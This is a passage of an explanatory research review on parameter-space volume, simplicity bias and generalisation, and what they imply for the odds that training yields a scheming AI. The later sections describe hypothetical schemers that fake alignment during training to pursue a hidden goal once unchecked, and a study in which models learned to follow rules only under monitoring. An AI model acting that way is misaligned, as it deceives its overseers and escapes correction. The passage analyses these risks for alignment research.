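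Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check gets worse as width increases, until it does no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. The proof covers functions whose output changes sign when the input changes sign. As the inner matrices grow, the entries of the product behave more and more like independent draws from a bell curve. Fitting the training measurements then provides no information about the others, just as with the two uncorrelated images earlier. For bell-curve weights, the remaining advantage over chance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent recovers W* in one such case, with two matrices, no nonlinear function, small starting weights and suitable measurements. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proven case in which guess and check is worse than gradient descent.

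Depth has the opposite effect. They proved that, with no nonlinear function and with weights scaled to keep the product at a constant size, the probability that guess and check fails to generalise falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the depth. The product of many random matrices tends to be close to a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of a single row. The theorem assumes that W* also has rank one, so depth helps by making random networks more likely to give the right kind of answer. There is no reason to expect the same benefit if W* had a higher rank.

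Their experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements followed both patterns, while gradient descent generally did well throughout. But the width theorem fixes how closely the weights must fit the training data and then lets the width grow, so it does not rule out that guess and check would generalise at any given width if the required fit were close enough. The result also shows that a Gaussian process can fail completely on one problem and do well on another, depending on whether the correlations between inputs are useful.

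On the other side, Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, proved that once there are enough examples, parameters drawn at random from those that fit the data will reproduce the true function exactly. The number of examples needed is at most the dimension of the whole parameter space, minus the dimension of the set of parameters that compute the true function, plus one. The theorem requires noiseless data, a network that can represent the true function, and smooth activation functions. It shows that gradient descent is unnecessary given enough data, but gives little information about which method does better with less data.

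### Counting networks directly

Two groups have used methods from physics to estimate volumes of parameter space without relying on random guesses to find networks that fit the data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used a kind of simulation that physicists apply to molecules. For each combination of training loss and test performance, they estimated the entropy, the logarithm of the volume of parameter space with that combination. In the journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), they report that at low training loss, across four tasks, the networks that make up most of the volume generally did better on test data than those that SGD found. The advantage was greater in narrower networks.

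Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile this result with Peleg and Hein's. They noted that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, and suspected that the answer depends on the amount of data. They allowed each weight only the values +1 and −1, so they could measure volume by counting settings of the weights. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights, so it has 2^75,958 possible settings. They estimated g(A, Q), the number of settings that get A training images and Q test images right. Among the settings that get every training image right, the counts fall so steeply on either side of the most common test accuracy that a randomly sampled setting would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to it.

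They estimated these counts with the Wang–Landau algorithm. It starts with the same estimate of g for every combination of A and Q, and moves through the space by flipping a few weights at a time. It accepts a move from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′) with probability

min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′))

It is therefore harder for the algorithm to move towards combinations with higher estimates. After each step, the algorithm multiplies the estimate for its current combination by a factor that starts at about 2.718. Common combinations get more visits at first, so their estimates rise faster, until the algorithm visits all combinations about equally often. It then replaces the factor with its square root and repeats the process, so the corrections get smaller each time. The longest run took 645 hours.

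Pakman and colleagues compared the results with those of networks trained with a version of gradient descent adapted to two-valued weights. They used three architectures on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, this time with all ten categories. Each cell below gives the test accuracy of random sampling in per cent, then that of SGD.

| Images and network | 30 training images | 300 training images | 600 training images |
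|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.8 |

SGD was more accurate in every case, but its lead shrank from 17–27 percentage points with 30 images to 7–12 with 600. Nearly all of the drop came between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, the lead grew slightly in three of the six rows, though by much less than the variation between training runs. With 600 images, random sampling reached 66–77% accuracy, whereas guessing among ten categories would give 10%. Volume therefore accounts for most of the generalisation in these networks, and training adds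 a smaller but substantial improvement.

Whether the advantage of training fades depends on how one measures it. Percentage-point gaps tend to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. Pakman and colleagues also trained the networks by full gradient descent, which uses every training image at each step. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so its relative disadvantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

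The amount of data may not fully explain why the experiments conflict. Pakman and colleagues say that Yang and colleagues worked in a "high sample regime", where they expect volume to matter more. But Pakman and colleagues still found SGD ahead with 600 images, whereas Yang and colleagues found that high-volume networks generally did better than those from SGD. To explain the conflict, more data would have to reverse SGD's lead, not just shrink it. Yang and colleagues also used ordinary continuous weights and looked for low training loss instead of perfect training accuracy, and either difference might matter. The effect of width is unsettled too. Wider networks did better under random sampling in five of the six comparisons with Pakman's base network, but Yang and colleagues found that high-volume solutions had a smaller advantage in wider networks. Alexander and colleagues proved that width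 can remove the benefit of the data altogether.

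## What the claims would mean for inner alignment

Flint drew no conclusions about inner alignment, but other writers have used Mingard's work in arguments about it. They mostly want to know whether ordinary training is likely to produce an AI system that behaves well only while its developers can still correct it. If training favors functions that take up more of parameter space, the answer depends partly on how much of that space such systems occupy.

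### Two rules that fit the same data

Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a gold coin in a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. The agent is a function from pictures of the game to moves. "Go to the coin" and "go right" give the same moves on every training level and differ only when somebody moves the coin. Inner alignment means getting the first function even though both fit the training data.

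In this case, developers can solve the problem by adding levels with the coin elsewhere. Deceptive alignment is harder to fix. Suppose that the agent has some other long-term goal and understands that it is in training. It goes to the coin wherever the coin is, because a poor score would lead training to change its goal, and it plans to pursue that goal later, when nobody can stop it. Moving the coin does not expose such a system, often called a schemer, because it gives the right answer on any example it recognises as training. Hubinger concludes that only the inductive bias of training determines whether the result is a schemer or a system that really has the intended goal.

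### From volumes to odds

To get from Flint's two claims to a prediction about schemers, one has to start by assuming that training samples functions by volume. If f₁ and f₂ both fit the training set S, each has a likelihood of 1, and P(S) cancels:

P_B(f₁|S) / P_B(f₂|S) = P(f₁) / P(f₂)

The odds now depend only on the two volumes, not on the training data. One then has to assume that volume halves with each extra bit in a function's shortest description. A function with a description 10 bits shorter would be favored by 1,024 to 1, and one with a description 20 bits shorter by about a million to 1. If the system with the unintended goal also computes the simpler function, training will almost certainly produce that system.

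The halving rule does not follow from the Levin bound, which only sets a ceiling on each volume. Suppose f₁ takes 20 bits to describe and f₂ takes 30, so their ceilings are 2^−20 and 2^−30. If the volume of f₁ is 2^−35 and f₂ reaches its ceiling, the more complex function is 32 times as likely. The measurements on networks with seven inputs suggest that something like the halving rule holds on average, but they don't guarantee it for the particular pair of functions that the argument about schemers concerns.

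Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, extend the argument to networks that fit their data imperfectly. They compare a region U of parameter space, which holds a "simple but misaligned" solution, with a region V, which holds a "complex but aligned" one. They use singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. For n training examples, and leaving out smaller terms, their formulas give

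log(odds of U over V) ≈ n(ℓ_V − ℓ_U) + (λ_V − λ_U) log n

Here ℓ is the average loss per example, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the required fit gets closer. A simpler solution has a smaller λ. Suppose the misaligned solution U has a loss 0.01 higher than the aligned solution V, but its λ is lower by 10. With 1,000 examples, the penalty for U's worse fit is 10 and the reward for its simplicity is about 69, so Bayesian learning strongly favors U. The two terms balance at around 9,100 examples, and beyond that Bayesian learning favors V. If both fit equally well, more data only strengthens the preference for the simpler one.

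Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the parameters that Bayesian learning prefers. λ may also not measure the right kind of simplicity. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Skalse argued that a Bayesian learner's inductive bias depends on its prior over parameters and its parameter-function map, both of which the theory abstracts away from. He described an artificial polynomial-fitting model that satisfies the theory's assumptions but, he argued, would favour complicated curves. Daniel Murfet, later a co-author of *You Are What You Eat*, agreed in the comments that the theory did not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well. The formula therefore shows how a simple, misaligned solution could win, but not which solutions a real network would treat as simple.

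### Is a schemer simpler?

To argue that schemers are simpler, Hubinger divides a capable system into a world model, a planning procedure, and a goal. He assumes that the training tasks are so demanding that every successful system must understand the world well, including what its developers want. The candidates then differ mainly in their goals. A system with the intended goal must contain either a full specification of it or a reliable pointer to the right part of its world model. A schemer can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one. Making the developers' goal more complicated therefore lengthens only the aligned systems' descriptions.

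In this argument, Mingard's work serves as evidence for what Hubinger calls low path dependence, the view that similar training runs reach much the same solution by whatever route. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards this view. But he also argued that deception is likely if the route does matter, because turning a system's rough early goals into long-term ones is a small change that quickly improves its score. Someone who refuted Flint's second claim would still have to answer this argument.

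A bias toward fast computation counts against the schemer, because it has to work out that cooperating now will serve its goal later, and an aligned system can avoid that step. A prior that depended only on the length of a program would not penalize this extra computation, so on Hubinger's account one should hope that networks do not have a true simplicity prior.

Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, also thinks schemers probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but he suspects that the advantage is tiny. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, since a schemer needs the concept of honesty too, if only to appear honest. A schemer can save only on the extra parameters needed to make a concept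 its goal once it has the concept. If the world model contains 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on Flint's two claims. Carlsmith thinks simplicity most plausibly helps by freeing parameters for other uses, and freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly matter. But if volume halves with each added bit of complexity, and training selects models in proportion to their volume, a 50-bit advantage means odds of about 10^15 to 1. Carlsmith does not assume that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity. He cites Mingard's results as possible evidence of a simplicity bias, but says he has not investigated them in depth. He suspects that the Levin bound is nearly vacuous, for much the same reason as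 Shah, but finds the experiments with Lempel–Ziv complexity more substantive.

The same arithmetic can also favour the aligned system, because, as Carlsmith points out, a schemer may need extra parameters to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect. If that reasoning took 60 bits and the schemer's goal saved only 50, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 in favour of the aligned system. Nobody can estimate the complexity of these systems to within ten bits, or even a thousand, so the strong form of the argument gives extreme odds without showing which system they favour.

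Carlsmith also argues that if training selected very strongly for simplicity, and the path it took did not matter, it should produce schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal, even one unrelated to their training. An agent trained to collect gold coins might try to maximise the amount of hydrogen in the universe, if that were the simplest goal to represent. Carlsmith doubts this would happen, partly because he doubts that the path can be ignored.

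### What should one count?

Much of the public dispute has been about a simpler kind of reasoning, the counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes it as reasoning that if a space has many more Xs than Ys, a draw from it will probably give an X, unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Many possible goals would lead a system to scheme, and only a few would make it do what its developers want for its own sake, so by this reasoning the system will probably be a schemer.

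Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so an enormous number of functions fit the training set, and almost all of them give wrong answers elsewhere. Yet trained networks learn to add. Networks that fail to generalise are also easy to make. Researchers have rewarded errors on a separate set of examples to produce networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Belrose and Pope conclude that having more ways to get an outcome does not make it more likely, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

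Critics answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings or algorithms instead of functions. If a network's weights store a program in a million bits, a program that needs 1,000 bits leaves 999,000 free to take any value. One that needs 1,010 leaves ten fewer free bits, so the shorter program corresponds to 1,024 times as many settings. Hubinger used this idea of free bits in the comments, and another commenter called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". A program that memorises the 992 sums must store about 14 bits for each, or roughly 14,000 bits. A program for addition is far shorter, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

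The reply also explains why an argument about schemers might hold even if the parody fails. A program that memorises answers needs more bits for every new training example, but a schemer does not, because it can use its understanding of the world to work out what its developers want. However, this assumes that the system already has that understanding and can use it to plan. It also assumes that network weights store programs, which Skalse's example of the identity function gives reason to doubt.

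The critics have not shown that a network is likely to learn a wrong goal just because most possible goals are wrong. A commenter gave the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The commenter also cited a 2023 version of the CoinRun experiment, in which moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to correct the agent's behaviour. The agent could have learned countless strange rules that fitted those episodes, but it learned to go to the coin. This is good evidence against the idea that networks usually learn an arbitrary rule that fits their training data. It is weaker evidence about schemers, since a CoinRun agent has no understanding of its own training.

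Belrose and Pope also argue that inductive bias works against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. They make this argument only briefly, and large language models already respond very differently to instructions that differ by one word. Carlsmith replied that counting and simplicity arguments both ignore the path SGD takes, so refuting them would not refute every argument for scheming.

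### What the experiments leave out

Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with random sampling, distinguishing functions only by their labels for 100 test images from the same collection as the training images. A schemer and an aligned system that behaved alike on such inputs would count as the same function. To compare them, one would have to divide their shared region of parameter space by their behavior in new situations. SGD could find the whole region about as often as random sampling does and still land in one part of it much more often than random sampling would.

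Hubinger gives the example of a network that learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. Colour and shape fit the training data equally well, but he says that networks consistently learn colour, as swapping the colours shows. An inductive bias can therefore be strong and predictable outside the training distribution, but predicting it in advance requires knowing which functions are simple for the network. Skalse thinks that finding the exact complexity measure would make this kind of reasoning easier. He guesses that for fully connected networks the measure is close to the size of the smallest logic circuit that computes the function. He expects it to vary with architecture, and in a later discussion he said that such differences could greatly affect which type of model training produces.

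Another gap is that a system with a simple goal may not compute a simple function. Mingard's measurements concern tables of outputs, while Hubinger's argument concerns the program that produces them. A system with a short goal and a detailed world model may behave in very complicated ways. If it also switches from cooperation to defection, its table of outputs may be more complex than that of a system that always cooperates. Belrose and Pope question whether an internal goal would predict behaviour. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many possible operation plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit, according to a classifier trained on past cases. If it searched harder, it would find plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than scheme to prevent lawsuits.

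The experiments also covered only supervised classification with no training errors. A language model cannot reach zero loss, because the same words can have several reasonable continuations. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, those actions affect what data it sees, so there is no fixed training set S. Developers also usually apply reinforcement learning to a network that is already extensively trained, so the volumes at random initialisation may no longer be the relevant prior.

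No published experiment appears to have measured whether schemers occupy more of parameter space than aligned systems. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) used rewards that could not distinguish always following a rule from following it only under monitoring. Reinforcement learning strengthened the second policy in models with certain traits from earlier training, but mostly not in control models. This fits Hubinger's argument, which requires that something other than the reward determine which of two equally rewarded policies training favors. But here that factor came from earlier training, so the result does not support the idea that schemers occupy more of parameter space to begin with.

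### Measuring the volume of a trained network

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) takes a step towards measuring the volumes directly. Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and change its parameters in a random direction until its predictions have changed by more than a small fixed amount. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the network's local volume, which is the probability that random initialisation would land in the surrounding neighbourhood. Most of the volume lies in a few directions that random choices nearly always miss, so this simple method underestimates it by millions of orders of magnitude. To reduce the error, they use information from the optimiser to search more often in directions where changes have little effect.

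For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimated the odds of drawing the trained network at random at about 1 in 10^(360,000,000), or about twelve digits for each of its roughly 31 million parameters. The figure means little by itself, but comparisons between networks can be informative. They trained two image classifiers, one normally and one with an added reward for mistakes on separate images. The second fitted its training data but generalised badly, and by the end of training it had the smaller local volume. They could detect this difference in volume even with ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

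Scherlis and Belrose hope their method will eventually help detect scheming, which would require this ability. But they tested it on an overfitting network, not a deceptive one. For much of training, the overfitting network had the larger local volume, and the order reversed only after about 30,000 steps. The method also measures a single neighbourhood of parameter space, while P(f) includes every region that computes f.

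Scherlis and Belrose think real networks probably don't sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior. Gradient descent moves faster in steep directions than in shallow ones, which distorts the distribution within a low-loss region. They find it more plausible that training chooses between separate regions according to their volume. If a schemer and an aligned system lie in the same region, we can't use this weaker claim to compare their probabilities. Even if they lie in different regions, current volume estimates are much too rough to show which is more likely. For a model like Pythia 31M, a 50-bit advantage would change the exponent of the estimate by only 15 out of 360 million.
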